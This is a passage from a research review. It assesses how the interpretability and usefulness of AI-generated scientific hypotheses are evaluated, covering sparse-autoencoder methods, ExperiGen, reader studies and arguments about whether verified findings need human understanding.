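Other researchers doubt that sparse autoencoders find real features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare. Four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, nearly all of them common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. HypotheSAEs uses TopK, so it may be less affected, but it could still miss rare features.

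They also trained autoencoders on the internal activations of real language models, with one part fixed at random values or kept close to them. These restricted versions scored almost as well as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 on an automated measure of interpretability, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of whether changing features can make targeted edits to a model. A high interpretability score is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features the model uses.

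The restricted versions were only partly random, though. The one that matched full training on interpretability could still learn a lot, because each direction could move up to about 37 degrees from its random starting point and the rest of the autoencoder trained normally.

The criticism matters less for hypotheses about headlines than for explanations of how a model works. If "mentions being surprised or shocked" predicts clicks on new headlines, it is a useful variable even if no language model uses it internally. Korznikov and colleagues also did not test autoencoders trained on text vectors, the kind HypotheSAEs uses.

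It is still unclear how much of HypotheSAEs' success comes from training the autoencoder. When Movva and colleagues replaced it with each of three simpler ways of getting features, average fidelity fell from 0.84 to between 0.55 and 0.64, and the number of significant hypotheses fell from 45 to between 23 and 30. But they didn't try the full method using a sparse autoencoder with random parts, which would be a fairer test and require few resources.

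Peng and colleagues had already answered some earlier criticism of sparse autoencoders. They accept that many other methods can detect or change concepts a researcher already has in mind, but argue that those methods are worse at listing unknown concepts that predict an outcome. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* makes the same defense. This is a good reply to the complaint that simpler methods do better on known concepts, but it doesn't answer the comparison with random baselines, because a partly random autoencoder can also produce a list of concepts.

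### Prediction and cause

One of HypotheSAEs' strongest hypotheses about Congress was that a speech containing "I ask unanimous consent" is more likely to come from a Republican. The variable is clear, since anyone can search for the phrase. But the phrase is a routine way to speed up business, and the majority party, which controls the agenda, uses it about three times as often as the minority.

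*Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* uses this case to criticize methods that accept a hypothesis because it predicts well. About 95% of the speeches in its data came from sessions with a Republican majority. When the analysis included both party and majority status, the coefficient was 0.28 for majority status and a non-significant 0.02 for party. In a Congress with a Democratic majority, Democrats used the phrase more.

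Movva and colleagues could not have found this in their own data, which covered only 2005 to 2007. Republicans controlled both chambers throughout, so being in the majority and being a Republican were almost the same thing. Separating the two required speeches from another period, and a person or system had to think of looking for them.

The paper's own system, ExperiGen, tries to automate that step. A Generator agent proposes a hypothesis. An Experimenter agent decides how to measure the variables and which other factors to control for, runs the tests and reports the size of the effect. The Generator uses the results to revise the hypothesis. After several rounds, the system accepts the hypothesis only if the *p*-value is below 0.05 divided by the number of rounds, and otherwise rejects it.

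On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, ExperiGen found that the first reply to a post succeeded 19.9% of the time and later replies 9.5%. It then tested whether this was only because first replies arrive sooner, and found that position and timing each had a separate effect. The effect of timing remained after ExperiGen controlled for writing quality and restricted the data to periods when the poster was probably still active. HypotheSAEs and HypoGeniC, which use only the text of each reply, could not have found these variables.

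Across ten tasks, ExperiGen found 157 significant hypotheses, HypotheSAEs 76 and HypoGeniC 37. Data scientists who reviewed the accepted hypotheses rejected fewer than 5% of ExperiGen's and 20% to 25% of the other methods'. In a separate experiment on headlines, the developers replaced the statistical tests with a rule that accepted any hypothesis with over 60% accuracy, and the number of significant hypotheses fell from 18 to five.

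The reliability of the checks depends on the agent that runs them. The developers tested the Experimenter on 20 hypotheses from published studies. With its default model, Qwen3-32B, it correctly validated 70% of the easy ones and half of the hard ones, which needed several steps or combined effects. With OpenAI's o3, it got 90% and 70%, and current models should do better. The correction for repeated testing is also too narrow, because it covers the rounds for one hypothesis but not the number of hypotheses tried. If ExperiGen tried 30 false hypotheses, each with a 5% chance of acceptance, it would accept 1.5 on average. The counts above come from a stricter test on new data.

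Five professors gave 25 ratings of ten hypotheses about ChangeMyView. Their average rating for overall quality, defined as clarity, specificity and testability, was 4.24 out of 5, and in 88% of the ratings they judged the hypothesis moderately or strongly novel. The professors also saw the full experimental design, including how ExperiGen had measured each variable, so the score partly reflects that explanation.

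The developers also tested one hypothesis by intervention, which was that sign-up forms on a company's website would do better if they were horizontally centered and had a soft shadow. ExperiGen had defined both variables exactly. For example, a form counted as centered if the distance between its middle and the middle of the page was within 8% of the page width. The company randomly split its web traffic between the old design and the new one. The new design got about 15,100 sign-ups and the old one about 3,400. This is strong evidence that the new design caused more sign-ups, but since it changed both variables at once, the test doesn't show whether the centering, the shadow or the combination was responsible.

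*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adds controls to the feature-selection step of HypotheSAEs, so that the system selects features that still predict the outcome after accounting for factors such as majority status. The researcher has to choose these factors in advance, whereas ExperiGen can generate them as it runs.

### Testing thousands of concepts at once

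*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* takes a different approach to false findings. It tests every concept an autoencoder can measure and names only those that pass. Suppose an economist randomly gives some people new information about inflation and asks everyone an open question. The framework has four steps:

1. A language model with a ready-made sparse autoencoder processes each answer and records which of about 10,000 concepts are present.
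2. For each concept, the economist sets up the hypothesis that the information made no difference to how often it appears.
3. A statistical procedure tests all 10,000 hypotheses together.
4. A language model describes the concepts that passed, and the system checks each description on answers it has held back.

The third step is necessary because testing so many concepts will produce many false positives. In the paper's example, the treatment affects 100 of 10,000 concepts. If the economist tests each at the usual 5% level and finds all 100, 5% of the other 9,900, or 495, will also pass by chance. About 83% of the 595 findings will be false.

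The simplest correction, dividing 5% by 10,000, would remove nearly all the false findings but also many true ones. The framework instead limits the chance of *k* or more false findings, with *k* chosen by the researcher. With *k* = 10, for example, the economist accepts that a few findings may be false but keeps the chance of ten or more below 5%. The calculation also accounts for concepts that tend to appear together.

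HypotheSAEs first selects the concepts that predict best, but the framework skips this step because it could discard important effects. Suppose the treatment raises the share of people who mention their rent from 1% to 3%. This triples the share, but whether someone mentions rent explains only about 0.5% of the variation in who received the treatment, so a method that selects by prediction might drop the concept.

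This design also makes it easier to establish causation. In the headline studies, the named variable is the proposed cause, but headlines that differ in surprise also differ in other ways. In the inflation example, the named variable is the outcome, and the cause is information that the economist assigned at random. If more people in the treated group mention rent, the information is the likely reason.

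The paper reports that the framework reproduced existing findings from three economics studies, refined others and found new ones. The framework can work with a few hundred answers because the autoencoder has already been trained on other text. However, that autoencoder works on activations inside a language model, so the comparison with random baselines applies more directly here than to HypotheSAEs. The check in the fourth step gives some protection, since the description of a feature without a clear meaning should score poorly.

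### What the names cost in accuracy

Named variables usually predict less well than algorithms that don't require them. The table compares the two in the studies that report both. The figures for judges are R², and the others are percentages of correct predictions.

| Prediction | Named variables | Algorithm without names |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' decisions, from mug shots | 0.006 | 0.033 |
| Which tweet is more persuasive | 67% | 81% |
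| Which image is more memorable | 60% | 75% |
| Which design people prefer | 88% | 87% |

The first row uses only grooming and heaviness. Adding the features researchers already knew about, along with people's guesses, raises the R² to 0.022, and more rounds of naming might raise it further. The other rows compare ExperiGen's hypotheses with specialized models, and in the last row, using named variables does not reduce performance.

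HypotheSAEs can lose accuracy at several steps, and putting features into words is only one of them. For headlines, the largest drop came when the autoencoder compressed the text vectors, before any naming. For speeches, accuracy fell only when the system cut 4,096 features to 20, and describing those 20 in words caused no further loss. For restaurant reviews, the description was the main source of loss and lowered the R² by 0.06.

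Methods with clearer variables generally also predicted better than other ways of generating hypotheses. In HypotheSAEs, replacing the raw numbers with sparse features made the descriptions much more faithful and raised the average predictive score slightly, from 0.706 to 0.717. ExperiGen's hypotheses predicted better than HypoGeniC's or HypotheSAEs' on almost every task, including on new data from other sources.

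The main exception is HypoGeniC's narrow lead on restaurant reviews, where one of its best predictors was whether the reviewer "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience". This alone explains 67% of the variation in ratings, but it is almost another way of saying that the rating is low. HypotheSAEs found that reviews mentioning food poisoning give 2.3 fewer stars on average. Such reviews are rare, so this explains only 2% of the variation, but a restaurant owner can use it to decide what to fix.

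## Studies of whether people can use the hypotheses

People may understand a hypothesis without making better decisions because of it. For example, a restaurant owner may understand that reviews mentioning food poisoning give fewer stars and still make the same decisions as before. Researchers can study how people use a hypothesis in three ways. They can ask people whether it is clear. They can have people apply it to new cases, such as marking which headlines mention someone being surprised, and check whether the marks agree. Or they can ask people to make a prediction or decision, and compare those who have the hypothesis with those who don't.

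A hypothesis can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Two editors may both call "emotionally engaging headlines" clear but disagree about which headlines fit the description. They may also agree on which headlines use surprise but pick the winning headline no more often than before, because the hypothesis is false or they already knew it.

Most studies only ask for opinions, such as ratings of novelty and feasibility. The three raters who called 29 of HypotheSAEs' 30 hypotheses interpretable did not have to apply them. For *AgentPanel* (2026), 20 researchers put their own scientific questions to a group of agents, read the agents' discussion and filled in a questionnaire about the ideas and the experience. Their answers can show whether they found the ideas useful, but not whether their research improved. HypoBench does test whether readers can apply hypotheses, but its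 readers are language models.

### Hypotheses about a model learning Diplomacy

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used both ratings and a prediction task. They trained a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate, form alliances and often betray each other. They wanted to know how its behavior changed over 25 rounds of training, and they got hypotheses from three sources:

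- **Summaries.** One language model summarized the games, and Claude Opus 4.5 proposed hypotheses from the summaries.
- **Single features.** A sparse autoencoder turned the text of the games into features. The researchers selected features that rose or fell during training, and a language model described each one.
- **Grouped features.** A language model merged features with similar descriptions, so that several features about empires and royal titles became one hypothesis about imperial role-play.

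Three developers of the training environment rated 54 hypotheses without knowing their source. They marked each one as interpretable or not, in much the same sense as for HypotheSAEs, and as helpful or not, where helpful meant they would want to explore it further.

In a separate test, LLM judges guessed which of two short excerpts came later in training. One excerpt was from the first five rounds and the other was from the last five. The judges did this for 50 pairs, with and without the hypothesis. The last column shows how many hypotheses counted as significant.

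| Source | Helpful, say experts | Interpretable, say experts | Significant with LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 90% | 86% | 3 of 14 (21%) |
| Grouped features | 85% | 83% | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Single features | 63% | 72% | 9 of 20 (45%) |

The source that the experts rated highest therefore did worst. The test put the summaries at a disadvantage, so this result doesn't show that fluent writing fooled the experts. Each excerpt had 250 tokens (words or parts of words), while a game record has about 50,000. Some of the summary hypotheses were about whole games, such as the claim that other players eliminated the agent early less often as training went on, which nobody could see in an excerpt that short.

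The excerpts were also chosen partly for their content. For a hypothesis that a behavior increased, the later excerpt came from a passage where the behavior appeared, while the earlier one was random. A judge could succeed by recognizing the behavior and following the stated direction, even if the behavior had not become more common. Yan and colleagues also tried drawing both excerpts at random, and the average gain in accuracy was then 8.3 percentage points for summary hypotheses and 7.0 for features, so the sources look much closer on this measure than in the table.

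It is also unclear which three summary hypotheses passed. The three from this source in the paper's main results have *p*-values between 0.65 and 0.75, so none is significant by the usual standard.

### What happened when people tried

Yan and colleagues then gave a similar task to 32 volunteers, using 12 hypotheses from grouped features and six from summaries. Each volunteer judged five pairs of excerpts without a hypothesis and then the same five with one. The study collected 277 answers.

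The volunteers' accuracy was about 48% without a hypothesis. It was higher with seven of the 12 grouped-feature hypotheses, but with only one of the six from summaries. Accuracy averaged 57% across the grouped-feature hypotheses and 32% across those from summaries.

An accuracy of 32% is worse than guessing, so some hypotheses seem to have misled people. Accuracy was 0% and 20% on the two summary hypotheses about a decrease in a behavior, perhaps because readers had to pick the excerpt in which the behavior was missing. Accuracy was also 20% on a grouped-feature hypothesis about foreign languages, and several of its excerpt pairs contained no foreign language.

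The results for single hypotheses are very noisy because each had only about eight answers. Eight random guesses have a 14% chance of including six or more correct answers, and the same chance of including two or fewer. If everyone had guessed, about five of the 18 hypotheses would have had an accuracy of at least 75% or at most 25%. Eleven did, so the differences are probably not all luck. But each hypothesis had only five pairs, and one misleading pair could lead several people to the wrong answer. The reported gains also compare every hypothesis with the same 48% baseline, although some pairs were probably easier than others.

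This is good evidence that other readers can't always use a hypothesis that experts approve of. The summary hypotheses may still be true, and the experts may have been right to want to explore them. The experts knew the environment well and saw three examples with each hypothesis, while the volunteers got a short description. A fairer comparison would have the same people rate and use the same hypotheses, and would give them longer excerpts for claims about whole games.

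A hypothesis can also be useful for one purpose and not another. Yan and colleagues added ten grouped-feature hypotheses to the instructions of a model that had not trained on the game, and the model's average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. One of the ten was about reciprocal exchange, which had not helped the volunteers. The paper reports a *p*-value of 0.006 for the improvement, which fits 20 games per group. It describes only ten, which would put the *p*-value slightly above 0.05, so the improvement is less certain than reported.

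### Breaking a finding down by subgroup

A reader may also need to know where a hypothesis holds. Suppose both parties use a phrase in 60% of their procedural speeches and 10% of their policy speeches. If Republicans give 700 procedural speeches and 300 policy speeches, while Democrats give 300 procedural speeches and 700 policy speeches, the phrase will appear in 45% of Republican speeches and 25% of Democratic ones. The difference arises only because Republicans give a larger share of procedural speeches.

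*Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* filters out such patterns with the controls it adds to HypotheSAEs. Before running the lasso, the system subtracts the subgroup's average from each feature and from the outcome:

*z̃* = *z* − average *z* in the subgroup

*ỹ* = *y* − average *y* in the subgroup

Only differences within a subgroup remain, so the invented phrase no longer predicts party. The system also gives more weight to texts from small subgroups, which would otherwise have little influence. In artificial data where the relevant topics were rare, this raised the match with the planted differences from 0.23 to 0.53, where 1 is perfect. The system does not work if a relation reverses between subgroups, so the paper also includes a version with a separate coefficient for each feature in each subgroup.

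The researchers then asked scholars to judge the results on real data. Two computational social scientists rated hypotheses about party differences in speeches to Congress, with speeches divided into policy and procedure. Two education researchers rated hypotheses about how well math teachers respond to students' errors, with lessons divided by how well the teacher managed behavior. The scholars did not know which method had produced each hypothesis.

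Raters first scored how helpful each hypothesis was for understanding the difference between the groups. They then saw the figures broken down by subgroup and rated whether the breakdown added anything to their interpretation. Both scales ran from 1 to 5. The table covers only the hypotheses that one method found and the other did not.

| Data and method | Helpfulness | Value of the breakdown |
|---|---|---|
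| Congress, plain lasso | 2.75 | 2.50 |
| Congress, with subgroups | 3.25 | 1.50 |
| Math lessons, plain lasso | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| Math lessons, with subgroups | 3.00 | 3.50 |

One hypothesis found with subgroups in the math lessons was that better teachers organize students into small groups and prompt them to explain concepts to one another. Keeping order is easy to confuse with teaching, so a reader might wonder whether this hypothesis is really about good discipline. The breakdown helps to answer that.

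For Congress, the breakdown was less useful for the hypotheses found with subgroups, which were about border security and the strength of the economy. Both are obviously policy topics, so the extra figures mostly confirmed what the scholars expected. A low score here can therefore mean the hypothesis was already clear.

These ratings cover only two hypotheses per method for Congress and three for the math lessons. Two scholars rated each one, so the total difference in helpfulness is six points over ten ratings per method. The scholars also didn't have to use the hypotheses, so nobody knows whether the breakdown would have improved their conclusions.

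### Chemists working with HALO

The closest thing to a test of scientists' decisions comes from drug research. In *HALO*, Jeon, Chang and colleagues (2025) built a system that helps medicinal chemists develop their own hypotheses. A hypothesis here is a candidate molecule that should improve several properties of a starting molecule at once. This is difficult because the properties conflict. For example, making a molecule more fat-soluble may also make it more toxic to the liver.

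HALO groups AI-generated molecules by which properties improved and which got worse. It then describes the patterns in each group and suggests ways to fix the weak properties. Finally, it lets the chemist combine fixes from different groups. Each suggestion includes the property to improve, the place on the molecule to change, the fragment to remove, its replacement, and the reason the change might work.

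Ten chemists with 8 to 15 years of experience did two 30-minute tasks, one with HALO and one with a simpler system. The simpler system had the same molecule generator and a chatbot, but not HALO's three steps. Half of the chemists started with each system, and each submitted seven molecules per task.

With HALO, the submitted molecules improved an average of 3.16 of the four target properties, compared with 2.25 without it. They were also more varied, with an average similarity of 46% instead of 58%. The *p*-value for the number of improved properties was 0.0039, which is close to the lowest possible for this test with ten people, so nearly all of them must have done better with HALO.

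But no laboratory tested the molecules. They were scored by ADMET-AI, a prediction program that HALO also uses. Both systems displayed predicted scores while the chemists worked, so HALO may have helped them get higher scores rather than design better drugs. Jeon and colleagues estimate that laboratory testing costs about $2,500 per compound, which would come to about $350,000 for all 140 submissions. Three of the ten chemists had also taken part in the interviews that shaped HALO's design.

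It is also hard to tell how much the chemists gained from understanding the suggestions, because they could apply one with a single click and watch the scores change. One chemist compared this to combining LEGO blocks. Giving half of the chemists the same suggestions without the reasons would show whether the reasons matter.

Some indirect evidence suggests that they do. The chemists pressed an "Insight" button whenever they thought of a plausible new hypothesis or direction, on average 1.8 times per session. They used the AI generator about nine times before the first press. Afterwards they used it between one and two times and edited molecules by hand slightly more often. This fits the idea that they now understood enough to continue by themselves. However, they also had less time left, and the simpler system had no Insight button, so the two can't be compared on this measure.

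### No shared scale

Three developers, four scholars and ten chemists provided most of this expert evidence. They worked on a board game, political speeches, math lessons and drug molecules, so the results may not apply to fields such as clinical medicine or physics.

The studies' results also can't be combined, because each study used its own scale. There is no way to compare 86% of yes-or-no answers with 3.1 out of 5, or with 3.16 improved properties out of four. Even the word "helpful" had different meanings. In the Diplomacy study, a helpful hypothesis was one the developers wanted to explore, while in the subgroup study it was one that helped scholars understand a difference.

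Research on explaining AI systems offers a partial model for such studies. In the user tests for *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), participants predicted a system's outputs before and after seeing explanations, and rated the explanations from 1 to 7. Researchers could do the same with scientific hypotheses to see whether the hypotheses people rate as clear are the ones that improve their predictions.

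### Predicting what a change would do

A stricter test would ask people to predict the effect of a change. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used this design for explanations of AI behavior. In one example, the model Gemma 3 27B said in 26 of 30 responses that a function returned numbers from 2 to 9, when the right answer was 2 to 11. After an agent renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made this mistake in only one of 30 responses. The familiar names had apparently caused the mistake.

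Each such experiment provides a question with a known answer. A predictor sees the original conversation and a proposed edit, and estimates how likely the edit is to change the frequency of the behavior by at least 30 percentage points. The answer counts as yes if the measured change was at least 50 points and as no if it was at most 15. Leaving out the cases in between reduces errors from noise. Even when the answer is no, the edit is a plausible one, because the agent thought it was worth trying.

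An explanation is useful if it improves these predictions. Karvonen and colleagues tested three tools for reading a model's internal activity, and none of them helped. The tools often detected both the feature that an edit targeted and the resulting behavior, but their output almost never included the causal link between them. The predictors were AI agents, so the study doesn't show whether the tools would help people.

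The news site could borrow this design. It would prepare edits to headlines, such as adding a mention of surprise or an exclamation mark, and measure how each edit changes clicks. Editors would then predict which edits raise clicks by at least 0.2 percentage points. Half of the editors would have the hypothesis, and the score would be how much more often they were right than the editors without it.

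Neither the exclamation-mark hypothesis nor the one about dimension 217 would help them. Including edits that reveal the cause of the surprise would also test whether knowing the mechanism helps. The same score could be used in any field where someone can make the change and measure the result, though in biology a single result might take months.

The readers in the test should be the people who will use the hypothesis. Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behavior. The explanations were confident and specific but often wrong, so they misled strong predictors, though they helped weak ones. Even clear explanations don't always help people. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) found that explanations did not improve people's predictions of a model's output, even for linear models, which researchers usually consider easy to interpret.

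Language models are poor substitutes for people as test readers, though they would be much cheaper. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, asked language models to predict how another model would classify texts. The predictors scored above 70% on several datasets when given only the task and the class names, and adding explanations changed little. When the researchers hid the class names, the best "explanation" was one that revealed the names.

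Language models can do much better than people when both are given explanations. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether people could recognize AI-written text. They were right 50.2% of the time without help and 51.2% to 55.2% of the time with explanations from five baseline methods. A language model used in place of a participant was right 76.4% of the time with explanations, probably because it could already recognize such text.

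Models may still be useful for a first screening. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) proposes using an algorithm to check whether explanations contain enough information for the task, then testing the most promising ones on people. Screening scientific hypotheses this way would save experts from reading those that could not help anyone.

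## Why interpretability gets less attention, and whether it should get more

Looking at the criteria evaluators use can test the claim that interpretability is neglected. The table covers 14 scoring forms, eight for experts and six for LLM judges. "Yes" in the last column means that the form includes a criterion for whether the hypothesis or its variables are clear, whatever the criterion is called. Related criteria, such as testability and helpfulness, don't count.

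| Evaluation | Raters | Criteria | Novelty | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human and AI ideas (2024) | Experts | Novelty, excitement, feasibility, effectiveness, overall | Yes | No |
| Ideas after 100 hours of work (2025) | Experts | Novelty, excitement, effectiveness, soundness, overall | Yes | No |
| Survey of 5,259 scientists | Experts | Probability, novelty, feasibility (which includes clear variables) | Yes | Yes |
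| Co-Scientist | Experts | Novelty, impact | Yes | No |
| ExperiGen | Experts | Quality (clarity, specificity, testability), novelty | Yes | Yes |
| HypotheSAEs | Experts | Interpretability, helpfulness | No | Yes |
| Diplomacy training | Experts | Interpretability, helpfulness | No | Yes |
| Hypotheses with subgroups | Experts | Helpfulness, value of the breakdown | No | No |
| MOOSE-Chem | Model | Validity, novelty, significance, potential | Yes | No |
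| Co-Scientist's tournament | Model | Novelty, correctness, testability | Yes | No |
| TianJi | Model | Scientificity, rationality, novelty, effectiveness | Yes | No |
| HypoArena | Model | Fit to the facts, going beyond the obvious, justification | Yes | No |
| HypoBench | Model | Novelty, plausibility, clarity | Yes | Yes |
| HypoForge | Model | Three pass-or-fail tests, grounding, causal plausibility, structural clarity, novelty | Yes | Yes |

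Eleven forms have a question about novelty, and six have one about clarity. This tally covers only the named studies and isn't systematic, so swapping a few of them could narrow or widen the gap.

Whether interpretability is neglected depends mostly on where the hypotheses come from. Six of the forms are for hypotheses based on a dataset, and five of those include a question about clarity. The other eight are for ideas that come from documents or a model's general knowledge, and only one of them, the survey of 5,259 scientists, includes such a question, under the heading of feasibility.

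None of the forms includes efficiency, which researchers usually measure directly, so the forms can't show whether efficiency takes attention away from interpretability. The forms also have no item on whether a reader can trace how the system reached the hypothesis, though HypoForge's mark for grounding in evidence covers part of this.

### What the surveys ask for

Calls for interpretability in surveys of the field are usually calls for this kind of tracing. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *From AI for Science to Agentic Science*, want agents that are "interpretable by design", with transparent reasoning and structured logs, instead of explanations added afterwards. Alkan and colleagues suggest that models write out the reasoning that led to each hypothesis. Neither proposal would necessarily make a vague hypothesis clearer.

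Wei and colleagues also argue that nobody can confirm a hypothesis is novel without tracing the steps behind it, because it might just recombine old patterns. That distinction matters to someone studying machine creativity, but a biologist mostly wants to know whether anyone has published the idea, and can find out by searching the literature.

The surveys treat interpretability as a future challenge but rarely as something to measure. Alkan and colleagues list clarity among the things evaluators need to assess. But they call measuring novelty "one of the central goals in hypothesis evaluation" and describe several automated ways to do it, and none for clarity. Their examples of principles for future evaluation standards are novelty, relevance, verifiability and scientific integrity. Kulkarni and colleagues list interpretability among the pressing concerns, but recommend combining criteria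 such as relevance, novelty and feasibility.

A newer survey, *Idea Generation in AI for Science* (Huang, Lee and Woo, 2026), does include "interpretability and idea quality" among its six dimensions for evaluating systems. The others are efficiency, reliability, causal validity, novelty and mechanistic depth. The survey proposes measuring the interpretability of equations by their length and number of terms, and checking how well the cited evidence supports hypotheses drawn from the literature.

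Neither measure involves a reader, so neither tests whether anyone knows what the variables mean. An equation that predicts clicks from dimension 217 alone would score very well for compactness because it has a single term. The sentence about emotionally engaging headlines could score well on evidence by citing ten relevant papers. The measures are still useful for comparing two equations with familiar variables, or for catching invented references.

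### Possible reasons for the gap

None of these surveys explains why interpretability gets less attention, so the explanations below are inferences, based partly on sourced facts.

Cost, the obvious explanation, may be why few researchers run studies with readers. A program can estimate novelty, but testing whether people understand a hypothesis requires people. Cost doesn't explain why so many forms leave out a question about clarity, because a language model can rate clarity as cheaply as novelty, and HypoBench uses one to do so.

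A related explanation is that automated search needs a number to maximize, and novelty provides one. Huang and colleagues warn that a system can score highly on a stand-in for scientific value while producing scientifically meaningless results. The link to interpretability is inferred, and developers can avoid the problem by also optimizing for structural clarity, as HypoForge does. But clarity scores carry the same danger. A system rewarded for sentences that an LLM judge finds clear might learn to write short, confident ones, even when no one can measure the variables in them.

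Another explanation is that researchers have no agreed measure of interpretability, and this is the one the sources come closest to stating. Wei and colleagues write that the field lacks a reliable, objective and scalable way to evaluate AI-generated hypotheses at all, and Huang and colleagues note that mechanistic depth is hard to quantify across fields. But novelty is also hard to measure, with automated scores agreeing only weakly with expert judgments, and it is still on 11 of the 14 forms.

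Interpretability may also get less attention because fluent text looks as if someone has already understood it, so evaluators don't think to ask whether it is clear. Huang and colleagues write that fluent reasoning can hide factual and mechanistic errors, and Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, warn that explanations that imitate human reasoning can create a false sense of understanding. The effect on evaluators is this report's inference.

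This explanation fits the tally best. Researchers can overlook the question of what a hypothesis means when their method produces a paragraph of good English, but not when it produces a numbered dimension, such as dimension 217. But the pattern could have other causes. Many of the studies based on datasets come from social science, where finding the variable is often the hardest part, and some of the researchers who developed the methods set out to produce interpretable hypotheses.

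Finally, experts may informally check what a hypothesis means. Oncologists chose leukemia drugs from Co-Scientist's list based on the proposed mechanisms, so they would probably not have chosen a drug for laboratory testing if they couldn't understand its rationale. This is also an inference, but if it is right, neglecting interpretability does little harm in fields with standard measures. Informal checks are less reassuring in other fields. When researchers carried out 43 proposed projects, they often had to change how they measured the outcome, even though expert reviewers had already read the proposals.

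### Is passing a test enough?

Whether interpretability deserves more attention depends on what understanding a hypothesis adds once it has passed its tests. One view is that understanding adds nothing essential, because a hypothesis is reliable if its risky predictions keep coming true, and whether it makes sense to anyone is a fact about people rather than the world.

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, oppose this view but set out some of the best arguments for it. Scientists already rely on colleagues and software they can't check themselves. Doctors used general anesthesia for more than a century without fully understanding how it worked, and the same is still true of lithium, a psychiatric drug. If AI can find a cure years sooner, people will die if we delay it until we understand it.

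The history of physics offers more support. King points out that Balmer's formula for the wavelengths of light from hydrogen came before the quantum mechanics that explains it, and that Kepler's laws came before Newton's. A physicist who insisted on the mechanism first would have rejected clues that led to it. Familiar explanations can also mislead. The standard picture of how phages leave a cell kept the biologists studying phage tails from the answer for years.

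Even on this view, the vague hypothesis about emotionally engaging headlines would fail because nobody can test it, but dimension 217 would be acceptable as long as it kept predicting clicks.

Heidari and Mohseni argue that tests are not enough, even if AI is more accurate and less biased than human scientists. They imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains why. They write that people should use its answers, but that science would have lost one of its essential aims, lasting and shared human understanding. By this they mean that people can explain a claim, challenge it, reject it if necessary, and keep doing the work without depending on a particular AI system.

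Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons why understanding matters. It is valuable in itself, it lets people notice and correct failures, and a society that doesn't understand what it relies on can't really decide its own direction. Evidence bears most directly on the second reason, which is strong if people who understand a finding catch its failures sooner than people who only retest it, but much weaker if automated retesting catches them just as quickly. Heidari and Mohseni accept that this reason would also carry less weight if people could verify that AI is reliable and shares their aims.

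They also answer the point about relying on colleagues and software. When a biologist trusts a statistician, the statistician understands the method and can answer questions about it, but nobody can do this for an AI's finding that no one understands. This is a good answer for statistics, but it doesn't work for lithium, which doctors have used without anyone fully understanding it.

Heidari and Mohseni's practical proposal allows for such cases. They call a finding "verified" when someone has checked it by accepted methods, and "understood" when people can also explain, defend and contest it. They propose that anyone may use a verified finding, but that papers should state whether a human can explain the result and whether their own arguments rely on results that nobody can explain. Researchers would first try to explain findings that would do serious harm if they failed or that many others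 depend on. Heidari and Mohseni admit that this leaves less money for finding new results.

Many results in mathematics could already receive the "verified" label. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large set of new results, many with proofs that a computer can check. The check confirms that a proof is correct, but a mathematician may still not know why the theorem holds.

For hypotheses, Heidari and Mohseni want a named researcher to be responsible for each question a team pursues, to be able to state the reasons for pursuing it, and to have real authority to reject the AI's suggestions. This is a modest but useful form of interpretability, because a researcher who can say only that the system ranked a hypothesis first has not given a reason to believe it.

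Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, also call understanding nature the central aim of science, though they support building AI scientists to pursue it. They worry about researchers who generate papers without understanding them. But they also say the purpose of science is to find out what is true about nature, and someone who trusts tests alone could agree with that. The two aims differ only when nobody can explain a true claim, which is the case Heidari and Mohseni address.

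### Formal versions and simpler models

King suggests separating the generation of hypotheses from their acceptance, to make them clearer without relying on readers. Language models could propose all sorts of ideas. Independent programs would then search for earlier work, translate each idea into a formal or executable version, check its consistency and work out what it predicts. They would reject any hypothesis that no observation could distinguish from its rivals.

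The advantage of translation is that it forces choices that English lets a writer avoid. Take the surprise hypothesis, with its threshold of 0.2 percentage points. Let *Y* be the click rate, let *S* be 1 if the headline mentions surprise and 0 if it doesn't, and let E stand for an average. The hypothesis could mean either of these:

E[*Y* | *S* = 1] − E[*Y* | *S* = 0] ≥ 0.002

E[*Y* | do(*S* = 1)] − E[*Y* | do(*S* = 0)] ≥ 0.002

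The upper line compares headlines that happen to mention surprise with headlines that don't. The lower line uses computer scientist Judea Pearl's "do" notation to describe what happens when an editor adds or removes surprise. If surprise headlines get more clicks only because they are shorter, the upper line could be true even if the lower one is false.

Both lines need a rule for deciding when *S* is 1, so a vague hypothesis should not get past this stage. AutoCog's psychological theories are clear for the same reason, since each has to run as a program.

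However, a formal translation can be exact and still get the meaning wrong. A language model that has to formalize "emotionally engaging" might count exclamation marks, and the result could pass every consistency check. Dimension 217 is already formal, so it would pass too. King acknowledges that formal verification can show that a new concept is consistent with stated premises, but not that it corresponds to a real regularity in nature. Someone still has to check whether the formal version means the same thing as the original sentence.

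Ordinary language can also describe a concept before scientists have a formal vocabulary for it, as King notes. This is a good reason to require translation into a formal language only when a hypothesis is up for acceptance, not when someone first suggests it.

Vinuesa and colleagues instead propose accepting some loss of accuracy in exchange for models that reveal simple, general mechanisms. One of their examples is Galileo's model of constant gravity, which implies that a stone and a feather should fall together. In air they don't, so Aristotle's account, based on density, describes everyday falls better. But Galileo had isolated a real cause, and physicists could later add air resistance to his model.

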